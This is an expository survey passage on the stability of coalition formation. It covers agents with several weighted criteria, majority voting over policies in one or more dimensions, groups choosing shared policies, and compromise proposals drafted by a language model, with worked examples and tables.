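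### A failure with two criteria

Three agents are enough to show what can go wrong with a second criterion. Say that the criteria are speed and accuracy, and that an agent alone or a group of all three scores (0, 0). Agent 1 gives speed a weight of 0.9 and accuracy 0.1. Agents 2 and 3 have these weights the other way round. The pairs are worth the following to their members:

| Pair | Speed, accuracy | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Value to agent 3 |
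|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | (3, 0) | 2.7 | 0.3 | – |
| {1, 3} | (0, 3) | 0.3 | – | 2.7 |
| {2, 3} | (2, 2) | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Agent 1 prefers to be with agent 2, agent 2 with agent 3, and agent 3 with agent 1. This is the same cycle as in Aziz and Savani's three-agent example. In every partition, some pair would gain by breaking away, so no partition is core-stable.

Here, though, the cycle comes from a rule that looks reasonable. Every agent wants more speed and more accuracy, and they all agree on how fast and accurate each group is.

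The full group is still Nash-stable, because an agent that left it would get nothing. If an agent alone scored (0.1, 0.1) instead, each agent would prefer being alone to being in the full group. No partition would then be Nash-stable or individually stable, because in every other partition some agent would want to join another agent that would welcome it.

If all three agents weigh speed and accuracy equally, {1, 2} and {1, 3} are worth 1.5 to each member and {2, 3} is worth 2, so the partition {2, 3} and {1} is core-stable. Any other shared set of weights, over any number of criteria, would also guarantee a core-stable partition, because the agents would again have a common ranking. But on the plane, the five agents A to E have no stable division into two groups, even though they all weigh the two attributes equally.

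The three-agent example also shows where Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's proof fails when weights differ. When agent 2 leaves agent 1 for agent 3, the list of values changes from (2.7, 0.3, 0) to (2, 2, 0). The highest entry falls because agent 1 valued the pair at 2.7, while agent 2, who left, valued it at 0.3. With equal weights, the same move would improve the list from (1.5, 1.5, 0) to (2, 2, 0).

Rădulescu and colleagues conclude that if agents negotiating contracts each consider only their own utility, the negotiations may never end, because agents can keep switching partners before anyone signs. For example, agents 1 and 2 might be about to sign when agent 3 makes agent 2 a better offer. Agent 3 might then leave agent 2 for agent 1, who then goes back to agent 2.

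### How different must the weights be?

The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues reports a theorem by Igarashi and Roijers that, however close the agents' weights are, some game with only two criteria and weighted sums has no core-stable or individually stable partition. The survey states this for any number of agents, but it can hold only for three or more. Two agents always have a core-stable partition, because they can form a pair if both prefer it and stay apart otherwise.

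A small change to the three-agent example shows how this is possible. If {2, 3} scores (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 2), an agent with equal weights values all three pairs at 1.5. The cycle then appears whenever agent 1 gives speed a weight above 0.5 and the other two give it a weight below 0.5, even if those weights are as close as 0.501 and 0.499.

Any three agents whose weights are not all the same can end up without a core-stable partition. At least one of them has different weights from both of the others; call it agent 1. Because its weights differ from agent 2's, {1, 2} can have results that are good for agent 1 and bad for agent 2. Likewise, {1, 3} can have results that are good for agent 3 and bad for agent 1. If {2, 3} is middling for both agents, and every agent finds being alone or all together worse than being in any pair, the same cycle appears.

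Pycia's main theorem covers a much wider class of preferences. It assumes that any three agents can form a group and that preferences vary widely, meaning roughly that each agent could rank its possible groups in any order. A core-stable partition then exists in every case if and only if any two agents always agree on how to rank the groups they could both join, leaving aside the group of everyone. Two agents with different weights fail this condition if results can take any values, because there will be some pairs of results where each agent prefers a different one.

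For a particular set of results, however, the weights may have to differ substantially. With the original score of (2, 2) for {2, 3}, the cycle requires agent 1 to give speed a weight above 1/2, agent 2 below 2/3 and agent 3 below 1/3, so the weights of agents 1 and 3 must differ by more than 1/6. A cycle in the opposite direction is possible, and also requires two agents' weights to differ by more than 1/6. If each agent's weight on speed is drawn at random between 0 and 1, about 22% of draws produce one cycle or the other.

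Small differences in weights can also create only small incentives to leave a coalition. With weights of 0.501 and 0.499, agent 1 values its two possible pairs at 1.503 and 1.497, so it gains 0.4% by changing partners, and the other two agents gain 0.2%. A small penalty for switching would be enough to keep a pair together.

This holds more generally if no result is negative. Suppose that no agent's weight on any criterion is more than 1 + δ times another agent's. Pick one agent, rank all groups by its weights, and form them from the top down as in the case of one criterion. Then no set of agents can leave and raise every member's value by a factor of more than

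$$(1+\delta)^2$$

In any set of agents that might leave, the member whose current group formed first is already in a group at least as good as the breakaway set, by the weights used for the ranking. Using this member's own weights can raise the value of the breakaway set by a factor of at most 1 + δ and lower the value of its current group by at most the same factor, so leaving multiplies the value it gets by at most (1 + δ)². If weights differ by no more than 10%, for example, every breakaway set has a member who gains at most 21%.

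The bound does not apply when results can be negative or when agents dislike something that others want. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) studies players who pool their budgets to produce goods and value those goods differently. When some players dislike certain goods, there may be no way to keep everyone together without some set of players wanting to leave, which means the core is empty. In one example with three players, keeping two of them satisfied leaves the third with a utility of at most 0, although it could get 1/3 by investing alone. The paper also measures how closely two players' valuations agree by their inner product (multiplying the two players' values for each good and adding up the results). It finds that conditions on the size of these inner products alone do not guarantee a non-empty core.

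### Finding a stable partition when weights are private

Ranking groups requires the agents' weights, but agents may be unwilling to reveal them or unable to put them into numbers. Igarashi and Roijers therefore make each group's results public but keep the utility functions private. Their search method has agents compare two groups at a time, and uses their answers to look for moves that would benefit an agent. The theorem proves that some games have no individually stable partition, but in their experiments with weighted sums, the search often found one after only a few comparisons.

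However, the search cannot be quick in every case. If there are as many criteria as agents, each agent can put all its weight on a different criterion, so the model can represent any hedonic game. This includes the games with size limits for which Bullinger and colleagues proved that deciding whether an individually stable partition exists is NP-hard. The argument relies on having many criteria, so it does not show that the problem is hard with only two.

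*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) applies the same three stability tests to agents built on language models, which may have several capabilities.

If an agent's utility function is not a weighted sum, its view of a group with varying results can also depend on whether it evaluates each job separately or the average result. Suppose a group scores (3, 0) on half its jobs and (0, 3) on the other half. Any weighted sum values the group at 1.5 on average under either method. But an agent that requires at least 1 on both criteria would accept the average result of (1.5, 1.5) and reject every single job, so two agents with this requirement could disagree about the group. Rădulescu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the search would work with such utility functions, or when agents are still learning what each group can achieve.

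## What if each group must settle on a common policy?

Agents often join a group because of what it will decide. Members of a party share a platform, residents of a town share a tax rate, and agents editing one document share its wording. Agents who compared themselves with their group's average treated that average as a forecast of the group's decision. In the models below, the members have to reach the decision themselves, and they may be unable to. Each agent has an ideal point, which is the policy it likes best.

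### Voting on a line and on a plane

With one attribute, a majority vote can settle the policy. Suppose five agents want to spend 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, and each prefers amounts closer to its own. The agent in the middle, the median voter, wants 30. Any lower amount loses to 30 because the agents at 30, 70 and 90 vote against it, and any higher amount, including the average of 44, loses because the agents at 10, 20 and 30 do.

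*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) credits this theorem to Duncan Black, who published it in 1948. It requires only that each agent likes a policy less the farther it is from the agent's ideal point in either direction. If a change needs a larger majority, more policies are safe from defeat. For example, when four of the five agents must agree, no proposal can defeat any amount from 20 to 70.

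On a plane, there is usually no safe policy, because every policy loses to some other policy. Suppose three agents are at A (0, 0), B (100, 0) and C (0, 100), and any two form a majority. Wherever the current policy is, at least one of the three lines through pairs of agents does not pass through it. Moving the policy straight towards that line brings it closer to both agents on the line, who outvote the third.

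A series of such votes can lead to a policy that nobody wants:

| Policy | Who votes for it | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 30) | Starting point | 42.4 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| (−29, 30) | A and C | 41.7 | 132.4 | 75.8 |
| (69, 128) | B and C | 145.4 | 131.7 | 74.5 |
| (69, −127) | A and B | 144.5 | 130.7 | 237.3 |
| (226, 30) | B and C | 228.0 | 129.5 | 236.6 |

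Each policy defeats the one before it by two votes to one, but after four votes all three agents are much worse off than at the start. They would then vote unanimously to return to (30, 30), which completes a cycle. Each majority in the table is a coalition of two agents that breaks up as soon as one member gets a better offer.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other if there are at least two attributes and no policy is undefeated. The proof covers any number of agents who judge policies by straight-line distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

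Undefeated policies can exist on a plane, but they require a rare balance. According to a 1967 theorem by Charles Plott that Miller describes, a policy is undefeated if it is one agent's ideal point and the other agents' ideal points form pairs on directly opposite sides of it. For example, if five agents have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1), no majority can defeat the policy (0, 0). If the ideal point at (0, 2) moved to (0.1, 2), a majority could defeat that policy.

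McKelvey concluded that whoever decides what the agents vote on could obtain any outcome. But Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the person setting the agenda must know everyone's preferences and be free to hold as many votes as necessary, with large jumps between policies. The agents must also vote for any improvement, however small, without considering later votes or making deals among themselves. In the table, every vote depends on gains of less than 2%, so agents who ignored such small gains would not have followed this path.

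The order of voting also matters. Parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy in the last vote, so the winner must be either that policy or one that a majority prefers to it.

The geometry also limits how quickly votes can move the policy away from the centre. A median line has no more than half the agents on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk's radius is r, a single vote can move the policy at most 2r farther from the yolk's centre. For the triangle above, the yolk is the circle that touches all three sides, and its radius is 29.3. Starting from (30, 30), it would therefore take at least 18 votes to reach a policy 1,000 away from the yolk's centre. Miller expects the yolk to be fairly small in most cases, and argues that descriptions of majority rule as chaotic are exaggerated.

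### How large must the majority be?

Requiring a larger majority can restore stability, but the majority must grow with the number of attributes. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, established the exact requirement. With d attributes, an undefeated policy always exists if a change needs the support of more than

$$\frac{d}{d+1}$$

of the agents. This assumes that the possible policies form a closed, bounded region without dents or holes, and that preferences are convex, so that a mixture of two policies is never worse for an agent than the less attractive of the two.

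The three-agent example shows why a smaller majority is not enough. With d attributes, suppose d + 1 agents are at the corners of a d-dimensional version of the triangle. Every policy lies off at least one face of this shape, and moving the policy towards that face benefits the d agents at its corners. So if d out of d + 1 agents can change the policy, no policy is stable. With five attributes, for example, five out of six agents can always agree to replace the current policy.

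For agents who judge policies by distance, a short argument shows that any larger majority is enough. Each majority leaves out fewer than 1/(d + 1) of the agents, so any d + 1 majorities must have a member in common. Each majority has a smallest convex region containing its members' ideal points. Any d + 1 of these regions overlap, because they all contain the shared member's ideal point. By Helly's theorem, all the regions then share at least one point.

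That point is an undefeated policy. If a majority preferred another policy to it, the ideal points of the majority's members would all lie on the other policy's side of the halfway line between the two, so the region around those ideal points could not contain the shared point.

A high threshold has a cost, because it also protects policies that most agents would like to change. In 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found a much lower threshold by restricting how the ideal points are spread. In the simplest case that meets their restriction, a very large number of ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region. An undefeated policy then exists if the required majority exceeds

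$$1-\left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^{d}$$

This threshold never rises above about 63.2%, however many attributes there are:

| Attributes | Any spread of ideal points | Even spread over a convex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 63.0% |

The undefeated policy is the average of all the ideal points. On a plane, the worst region for it is a triangle with agents spread evenly across it. A line through the average point, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle two-thirds as high and two-thirds as wide. This smaller triangle contains 4/9 of the agents, so at most 5/9 can be on the other side and prefer a change. If the agents were instead divided equally among the three corners, the same line would leave 2/3 of them on the other side. The lower threshold therefore depends on agents filling the space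 between the extremes, and does not apply to a population split into a few separate camps.

### Choosing groups as well as policies

Agents who lose a vote may be able to leave for a group whose policy they prefer. Economists have studied this choice in jurisdictions such as towns, whose residents share the cost of public services and must agree on how much to provide. A large town can spread the cost among more people, but its residents may find it harder to agree.

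In the working paper *Stable Partitions in a Model with Group-Dependent Feasible Sets*, Le Breton and Weber (2003) give each group its own list of possible policies. New members may add options, for example by bringing money for a larger project, or remove options, for example by rejecting certain policies. If the policy stays the same, no agent minds having more members in its group.

One extreme case of adding options is a threshold: groups of a certain size can adopt any policy, and smaller groups can adopt none. Le Breton and Weber's result for this case depends on the Nakamura number ν, the smallest number of groups above the threshold that can have no member in common to all of them. If no two separate groups can both reach the threshold and preferences are convex, the full group has a core-stable policy whenever the number of attributes d satisfies

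$$d \le \nu - 2$$

Suppose there are 100 agents and the threshold is 67. A group that meets the threshold leaves out at most 33 agents, so any three such groups share a member, but four such groups may not. The Nakamura number is therefore 4, and the guarantee covers two attributes. With a threshold of 51, the Nakamura number is 3 and the guarantee covers only one attribute.

These limits are the same as Greenberg's, so letting agents form separate groups does not make stability easier here. In the three-agent example, suppose two agents can run a joint project but one alone cannot. A group of all three is unstable because two of them can always agree on a policy they both prefer. A pair is also unstable. Its members are at least 100 apart, so one of them is at least 50 from the pair's policy. That agent can offer to work with the agent left out, on condition that the new pair adopts the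 first agent's ideal policy. Both gain, since the agent left out had no project.

Even with one attribute, stability depends on whether members add or remove options. Consider agents with ideal points at 0, 1 and 2. Each receives 3 if it is alone and 6 if it is in a pair, minus its distance from the policy. The agents at 0 and 2 can agree only on policy 0 or policy 2. A pair that includes the agent at 1 can agree only on policy 1, and all three together cannot agree on anything. This leads to the following cycle:

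| Pair and its policy | Payoffs to the agents at 0, 1 and 2 | Who forms a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, policy 1 | 5, 6, 3 | 0 and 2, with policy 0 |
| 0 and 2, policy 0 | 6, 3, 4 | 1 and 2, with policy 1 |
| 1 and 2, policy 1 | 3, 6, 5 | 0 and 2, with policy 2 |
| 0 and 2, policy 2 | 4, 3, 6 | 0 and 1, with policy 1 |

If all three are alone, any two would rather form a pair, so no division is core-stable. Le Breton and Weber prove that a core-stable division exists if a group can choose exactly the policies that all its members accept, and if acceptance follows the order of the line. The second condition means that each agent accepts an unbroken range of policies that includes its ideal point, and that any policy two agents accept is also acceptable to everyone between them.

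When members add to a group's options, the problem can arise instead when agents move one at a time. In another of Le Breton and Weber's examples, six agents choose among left, middle and right policies, and the only restriction is that agent 3 cannot carry out the middle policy alone. At first, agents 1 and 4 are on the left, 2 and 3 in the middle, and 5 and 6 on the right.

Agent 2 moves left to be in a larger group. Agent 3 cannot continue alone, so it moves right, which makes the group on the right large enough to attract agent 1. With agent 1 gone, agent 2 returns to the middle, agent 3 rejoins it, and agent 1 goes back to the left. No division in this example is Nash-stable. (The working paper gives agent 1's value for the middle policy as 3, which would allow agents 1, 2 and 3 to settle there. Any value between 1 and 2 gives the intended result.)

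Their results for one attribute, with a finite list of policies and the same benefit from group size for every agent, form a curious pattern:

| Effect of new members | Nash-stable division, if each agent has a single favourite point | Core-stable division, if agents judge policies by distance |
|---|---|---|
| They add options | May not exist, unless options depend only on the group's size | Always exists |
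| They remove options | Always exists | May not exist |

The two columns assume different preferences, so the six-agent cycle on the left is consistent with the guarantee of a core-stable division on the right. The cycle relies on agents whose liking for a policy does not fall evenly with its distance from their ideal.

Public services financed by a tax on wealth are a practical case of adding options. A group may fix its tax rate, so that a newcomer's money improves the service, or fix the level of service, so that a newcomer lowers everyone's tax rate. Le Breton and Weber explain that the two arrangements are equivalent when agents can leave together but not when they move alone. If everyone is equally wealthy and the benefit from the service is added to the benefit from private spending, a Nash-stable division exists under both arrangements, but a core-stable one may not. If wealth is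 unequal, even a Nash-stable division may not exist when groups fix the level of service.

More is known about when a single group is efficient, meaning that for any division of the agents into smaller groups, some common policy would leave no one worse off than under that division. Le Breton and Weber cite a theorem by Roger Guesnerie and Claude Oddou for policies with d attributes. A single group is efficient if and only if, for any division, every set of d + 1 agents could find a policy for the whole society that leaves none of those d + 1 agents worse off. It is therefore enough to check every pair of agents when policies have one attribute, and every set of six when they have five.

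### Merging around compromise proposals

Voting can cycle partly because each winning policy becomes the one the next proposal must beat. In *United for Change* (2020), Edith Elkind, Davide Grossi, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon study a process in which the existing policy stays fixed while agents look for a popular alternative. An agent approves any proposal closer to its ideal point than the existing policy is. Each group supports one proposal that all its members approve.

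The groups change through compromises. Agents from two or more groups can unite around a new proposal if the resulting group is larger than any of the groups they came from. Members who do not approve of the new proposal stay in their old groups. The process succeeds if it ends with a group that contains every supporter of the most popular proposal.

This process always ends. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022) prove this for compromises between two groups in *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation*. They give each group a score of 2 to the power of its size, add up the scores, and subtract the number of groups. A compromise creates a group with at least one more member than either old group, so its score is at least as large as their combined scores. The result of the calculation rises with every compromise, so n agents can make at most 2ⁿ compromises.

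If policies can vary continuously, compromises between two groups are enough for success, whatever the number of attributes. Suppose no outsider can join the largest group, even if that group changes its proposal. Then every outsider must want to move from the status quo in a direction broadly opposite to the group's. A small step in that direction would suit all the outsiders, so any two of their groups can merge. Eventually only two groups remain, and a compromise between them can draw supporters from among all the agents.

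This argument fails when the policy is a set of yes-or-no decisions, because agents cannot take arbitrarily small steps. If the status quo is "no" on every issue, an agent approves a package of changes when it wants more than half of them. Five agents and three possible changes, x, y and z, are enough to cause trouble:

| Group's proposal | What its members want |
|---|---|
| y | One wants only y, the other wants x and y |
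| z | One wants only z, the other wants x and z |
| x | Its one member wants only x |

Three of the five agents would approve x, but each is in a different group. No two groups can form a group of three around any proposal, so two groups cannot start a compromise on their own, and all three must negotiate together.

*United for Change* proves that with d yes-or-no issues, up to d groups or more may need to compromise at once. The exact numbers are three groups for three issues and five for four. Elkind and colleagues show that the number can grow exponentially. When d − 1 is a multiple of 27, their construction needs at least

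$$\binom{(d-1)/9}{(d-1)/27}-1$$

groups, which is 494 for 109 issues and 3,002 for 136. For fewer than 82 issues, the earlier bound of d is the stronger of the two. On the other side, *United for Change* proves that compromises among 2^(d−1) + (d + 1)/2 groups are always enough, so the number for ten issues is somewhere between 10 and 517.

Even when compromises between two groups at a time are enough, finding the right one may be difficult. Elkind and colleagues prove that finding the most popular proposal is NP-hard, whether policies are continuous or made up of yes-or-no issues. If policies are continuous and the number of attributes is small and fixed, the most popular proposal can be found efficiently.

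The order of compromises also matters. With continuous policies, n agents can succeed in at most n² + 1 steps if they follow a good order. For 10,000 agents, that is about 100 million steps. In a bad order, they may need about 750 trillion, though the example that proves this has as many attributes as agents. There is probably no efficient way to find the last compromise in the good order.

Success in this process means only that a group has gathered all the supporters of a popular change. If the agents adopted the change, another majority might form against the new status quo, as in the three-agent voting example.

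### Compromises drafted by a language model

*United for Change* does not explain where the compromise proposals come from. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, used a language model to write them. They simulated 10 to 1,000 agents trying to agree on a sentence of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote each agent's ideal sentence. A separate program converted every sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings would be close together.

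Each agent began in its own group. At every step, a mediator program selected two groups and asked the language model to combine their sentences. In the main version, the model wrote ten candidates, and the mediator chose the one closest to the average of the two groups' positions, weighted toward the larger group. Agents then voted on whether to join a new group around that sentence. Unlike in the original process, they could move to a smaller group, and in some runs they sometimes accepted a sentence farther from their ideal than the status quo. The process stopped when one group contained at least half of the agents.

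Briman and colleagues compared five mediators by the average number of steps they took:

| Mediator | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Ten candidates, first wording of the instructions | 4.8 |
| Ten candidates, second wording | 5.1 |
| Ten candidates, third wording | 5.5 |
| One candidate | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

The drafts clearly helped, since random sentences took more than five times as long as any other method. Asking for several candidates and choosing among them also helped. The three wordings differed little, and the paper is inconsistent about which was best. It is the first according to the table, but the second according to the discussion.

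The averages must come mostly from runs with ten agents. Going from separate agents to a group of five takes at least four mergers, so 4.8 steps is close to the minimum. With 20 agents, the minimum is nine mergers.

Briman and colleagues also tested a rule that let members leave for a new group only if enough of their current group approved. This brought the final sentence closer to its supporters' ideal sentences. But when agents also accepted only proposals closer to their ideals than the status quo, some runs had not finished after 10,000 steps. All other combinations of settings led to agreement. The researchers report the same patterns with two other OpenAI models, GPT-3 Davinci and GPT-4o mini, and in simulations where agents chose a point on a plane instead of a sentence.

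No person judged the sentences in these simulations. The mediator chose drafts using the same distance measure that determined the agents' votes, so the results depend on how well that measure reflects what people would accept. The simulations also stopped as soon as a large enough group formed, without checking whether some of its members would rather leave together for another proposal. Briman and colleagues list that test as future work.

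## What restores stability when agents differ in many attributes?

Allowing more groups restores stability for the five agents A to E, but the limit on groups is often fixed. Other changes can also guarantee a stable division, though each has a drawback. Agents can add up distances instead of averaging them, groups can refuse newcomers, or agents can tolerate some disadvantage before they move. Certain restrictions on preferences also work.

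### Adding up distances

Suppose each agent wants the smallest total distance to its groupmates, not the smallest average. Let Φ be the total distance within all groups, counting each pair once. When an agent moves, only the pairs that include it change, so Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's total distance. Every move that an agent prefers therefore lowers Φ. This makes Φ a potential function, so the moves must end at a Nash-stable partition, regardless of the number of attributes.

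Bogomolnaia and Jackson used the same method to prove their theorem about agents who value each other equally. In their model, an agent may always leave its group to be alone. Every agent would do so here, which would make the result trivial. But the proof still works under a limit on groups, because the limit only removes some of the possible moves.

For the five agents and two groups, the moves can run as follows:

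| Division | Total distance within groups | Agent who moves | Its total before | Its total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {B, C, D}, {A, E} | 286.3 | B | 158.3 | 156.7 |
| {A, B, E}, {C, D} | 284.7 | E | 191.2 | 190.9 |
| {A, B}, {C, D, E} | 284.4 | C | 144.4 | 139.9 |
| {A, B, C}, {D, E} | 279.9 | Nobody | – | – |

These three moves also occur in the cycle under averaging. But D now stays with E, because joining the other three would raise its total from 93.0 to 262.9. The last division has the lowest total.

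D's decision also shows that an agent who adds up distances will, oddly, avoid large groups, even groups of agents similar to itself. It would rather have one companion at a distance of 9 than ten at a distance of 1. That makes sense if each groupmate adds a separate burden, such as another colleague to translate for, but less sense if the agent wants a typical groupmate to be like itself.

The proof also works only if all agents measure distance the same way. Suppose agent 1 is at (0, 0), agent 2 at (1, 3) and agent 3 at (2, 1), and they can form up to two groups. If agent 1 counts only the first attribute and the other two count only the second, agent 1 is closer to 2 than to 3, agent 2 is closer to 3 than to 1, and agent 3 is closer to 1 than to 2. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather join the third agent. If all three are together, each would rather be alone. So no division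 is Nash-stable, although three agents with a common measure of distance always have a stable division into at most two groups.

Even when a stable division must exist, agents may take a very long time to reach it. Gairing and Savani proved in *Computing Stable Outcomes in Symmetric Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that finding a stable division is PLS-complete, as Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023) report in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*. This means it is among the hardest problems of finding a solution that no single small change can improve, and nobody knows an efficient method for these problems. It also means that the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of agents. These results cover agents who may like or dislike one another, so they do not show how long agents represented as points on a plane would take.

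A division is core-stable if no group of agents would all do better by leaving to form their own coalition. Such a division may not exist even when each agent values a coalition by adding up the values it assigns to the other members. *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even when any two agents assign each other the same value.

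### Averaging can fail without a limit on groups

In a fractional hedonic game, each agent assigns a value to every other agent and judges a group by the average value of its members. The agent counts itself as zero in this average, so it values a pair at half the value it assigns to its partner. Milchtaich and Winter's rule is slightly different because it leaves the agent out of the average. In a fractional hedonic game, agents can also assign positive values to others, and any number of groups can form.

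Brandl, Brandt and Strobel (2015), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, give an example with four agents who value each other equally but have no Nash-stable division. Agent 1 and each of the others value each other at 1. Agent 4 and each of agents 2 and 3 value each other at 3, while agents 2 and 3 value each other at −5. The agents can move in this cycle:

| Division | Agent who moves | Average before | Average after |
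|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| {2}, {1, 3, 4} | 4 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| {3}, {1, 2, 4} | 4 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

The last move restores the first division. Every other division is unstable too, because agent 1 never wants to be alone and agents 2 and 3 can't share a group.

If the agents added up the same values instead of averaging them, the groups {2} and {1, 3, 4} would be stable. Agent 4 would get a total of 4 from agents 1 and 3, but only 3 from agent 2, so it would stay. When agents average, agent 4 leaves to join agent 2 because agent 1 lowers its average. An agent who averages may leave a group to get away from a groupmate it likes only a little, which an agent who adds up values never has reason to do.

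(Brandl and colleagues say that Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved core stability for agents who add up equal mutual values. Other papers describe the theorem as being about Nash stability, which is what the potential function proves.)

### Letting groups refuse newcomers

If members can refuse anyone who would make them worse off, {A, B} and {C, D, E} is stable, because A and B would refuse C. Under the average-distance rule, consent guarantees an individually stable division for any number of attributes and any limit m. One such division leaves m − 1 agents alone and puts everyone else in one group. An agent that is alone has no dissatisfaction, so it doesn't want to leave and will not admit anyone who differs from it. Members of the large group may want to leave, but no one will admit them and the limit prevents them from forming a new group. If some agents are identical, the same argument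 works when m − 1 kinds of agent each have their own group and everyone else shares one. If there are no more than m kinds, each kind can have its own group.

This guarantee is easy to obtain because individual stability ignores how badly off the excluded agents are. The division {A} and {B, C, D, E} is individually stable even though B is at an average distance of 89.3 from its groupmates and only 47 from A. Of the 15 ways to split the five agents into two groups, ten are individually stable, including all five in the cycle, so requiring consent stops the cycle by keeping the agents in whichever division they are already in.

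A majority vote may be less restrictive than a veto, but the result can depend on how the rule treats ties. B wants to join A and E, which would lower A's average distance from 81.4 to 64.2 and raise E's from 81.4 to 95.6. If more than half of the members must gain, B must stay out. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe let a newcomer in if at least as many members gain as lose, so B would join. E would then want to move to C and D, but both would refuse.

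Consent restores stability less reliably when agents want company, because being alone no longer satisfies them. In another example from Brandl and colleagues, five agents sit in a ring. Each values the next agent clockwise at 2, the next one anticlockwise at 1, and everyone else at −4. In any group of three or more, at least one agent would rather be alone. Two neighbours who are both alone would rather pair up. That leaves only divisions into two pairs and a single agent. In each of these, a member of one pair prefers the single agent to its current partner, and the single agent would accept it, so no division is individually stable.

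Brandl and colleagues left open whether requiring consent is enough for stability when agents value each other equally and judge a group by the average of those values. In their 2022 paper on individual stability, Brandt and colleagues showed that it is not. They also studied agents who care only about the size of their group, and found an example with 15 agents and no individually stable division. The smallest example known before that, from Bogomolnaia and Jackson, had 63 agents. But if each agent has a favourite size and likes a group less the further its size is from that in either direction, moves with consent always end at a stable division.

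Agents may also fail to find a stable division that exists. Suppose agents come in two types, red and blue, and each cares only about the share of red agents in its group. An individually stable division always exists, but Brandt and colleagues show that moves with consent can cycle. Deciding whether some sequence of moves leads from a given division to a stable one is NP-hard.

A stronger veto, under which an agent needs the consent of both the group it joins and the group it leaves, guarantees a stable division. Every move then makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so no division can recur and the moves must end. Aziz and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a stable division under this rule when agents add up values, whether or not the values are mutual. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, show that a stable division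 also exists when sets of agents may leave together, provided those they leave behind can object. However, the veto can trap agents. If a wants to be with b and b wants to be alone, the pair is stable because a will not consent to b leaving.

### When members share the same fortunes

Consent works much better if whatever helps one member of a group helps all of them. In *Structural Stability of a Family of Group Formation Games*, Wang, Moharrami and colleagues (2021) study agents who have positions in a space with any number of dimensions and bring resources to their group. A group is stronger if its members have more resources in total and are less spread out, as measured, for example, by the distance between the two members farthest apart. Every member benefits equally from the group's strength. Street gangs are one application, since more members offer more protection but a larger territory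 is harder to coordinate.

Wang and colleagues prove that if an agent may join any group it would not weaken, and groups may form freely, then a stable division always exists and the agents reach one regardless of the order in which they move. The same is true when several members of one group can move together to another group that accepts them all.

The proof, like Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's for a common ranking of groups, lists every agent's benefit from highest to lowest. When agents move to another group, only those they leave behind can lose. Those left behind had the same benefit as the movers did before the move, which is less than the movers have now. So the first entry in the list that changes always rises, and the moves must end. If groups do not affect one another, this argument also holds under a limit on groups.

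This argument does not work for the five agents on the plane because groupmates can disagree about a newcomer, as A and E do about B.

In Milchtaich and Winter's distance-from-the-average model, every stable division of agents on a line gives each group its own interval. In Wang and colleagues' model, stable groups can overlap, and one can even lie inside another's territory, the smallest convex region that contains the other group's members. But under some further assumptions, these overlaps cannot form a cycle. For example, if group A has members in group B's territory, and B has members in group C's, then C has none in A's.

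### Tolerating some disadvantage

Agents may stay where they are if moving would bring only a small gain. A division is stable up to a factor α if, for every agent i in a group G with other members, and every other group H,

$$d_i(G) \le \alpha \, d_i(H)$$

Ahmadi and colleagues found methods for exact stability when agents lie on a line. Mapping agents with any number of attributes onto a line and dividing them there gives only a weak guarantee, because the mapping distorts distances so much that α grows in proportion to the number of agents. Ahmadi and colleagues also showed that leaving out a fraction ε of the n agents reduces α for the rest to the order of (log² n)/ε.

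The fixed α that Aamand and colleagues guarantee comes from a method with four steps, which works for any distances that obey the triangle inequality:

1. Choose m agents as centres, each time picking the agent farthest from the centres chosen so far. Let R be the smallest distance between two centres. Every agent is then within R of some centre.
2. Set r = R/15 and build small groups around hubs. The next hub is the agent with the most agents within r of it, among those more than 6r from all earlier hubs. If there are s agents within r of the hub, counting itself, they start the small group. Then add s agents who are between 2r and 3r from the hub, or everyone within 3r if there are too few.
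3. When no new hub is possible, put each remaining agent in the oldest small group whose hub is within 7r.
4. Attach each small group to the nearest centre, which leaves m groups.

The second step is meant to keep outsiders from being too close to a small group. If an outsider's average distance from the group were below r/4, more than half of the members would be within r/2 of it. A circle that small can't contain both members from around the hub and members added from farther out, because the two kinds are at least r apart. The outsider also can't have had a denser crowd around it than the hub had, because it would then have become a hub first, unless it was near an older hub. In that case, the older group would have taken the leftover agents near it.

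An outsider's average distance from any small group is therefore at least r/4, or R/60. Merging small groups cannot bring this average below R/60. Agents who end up in the same group are at most 4R apart. Aamand and colleagues do not state a value for α, but these bounds imply that 240 is enough. No later paper seems to have lowered this value.

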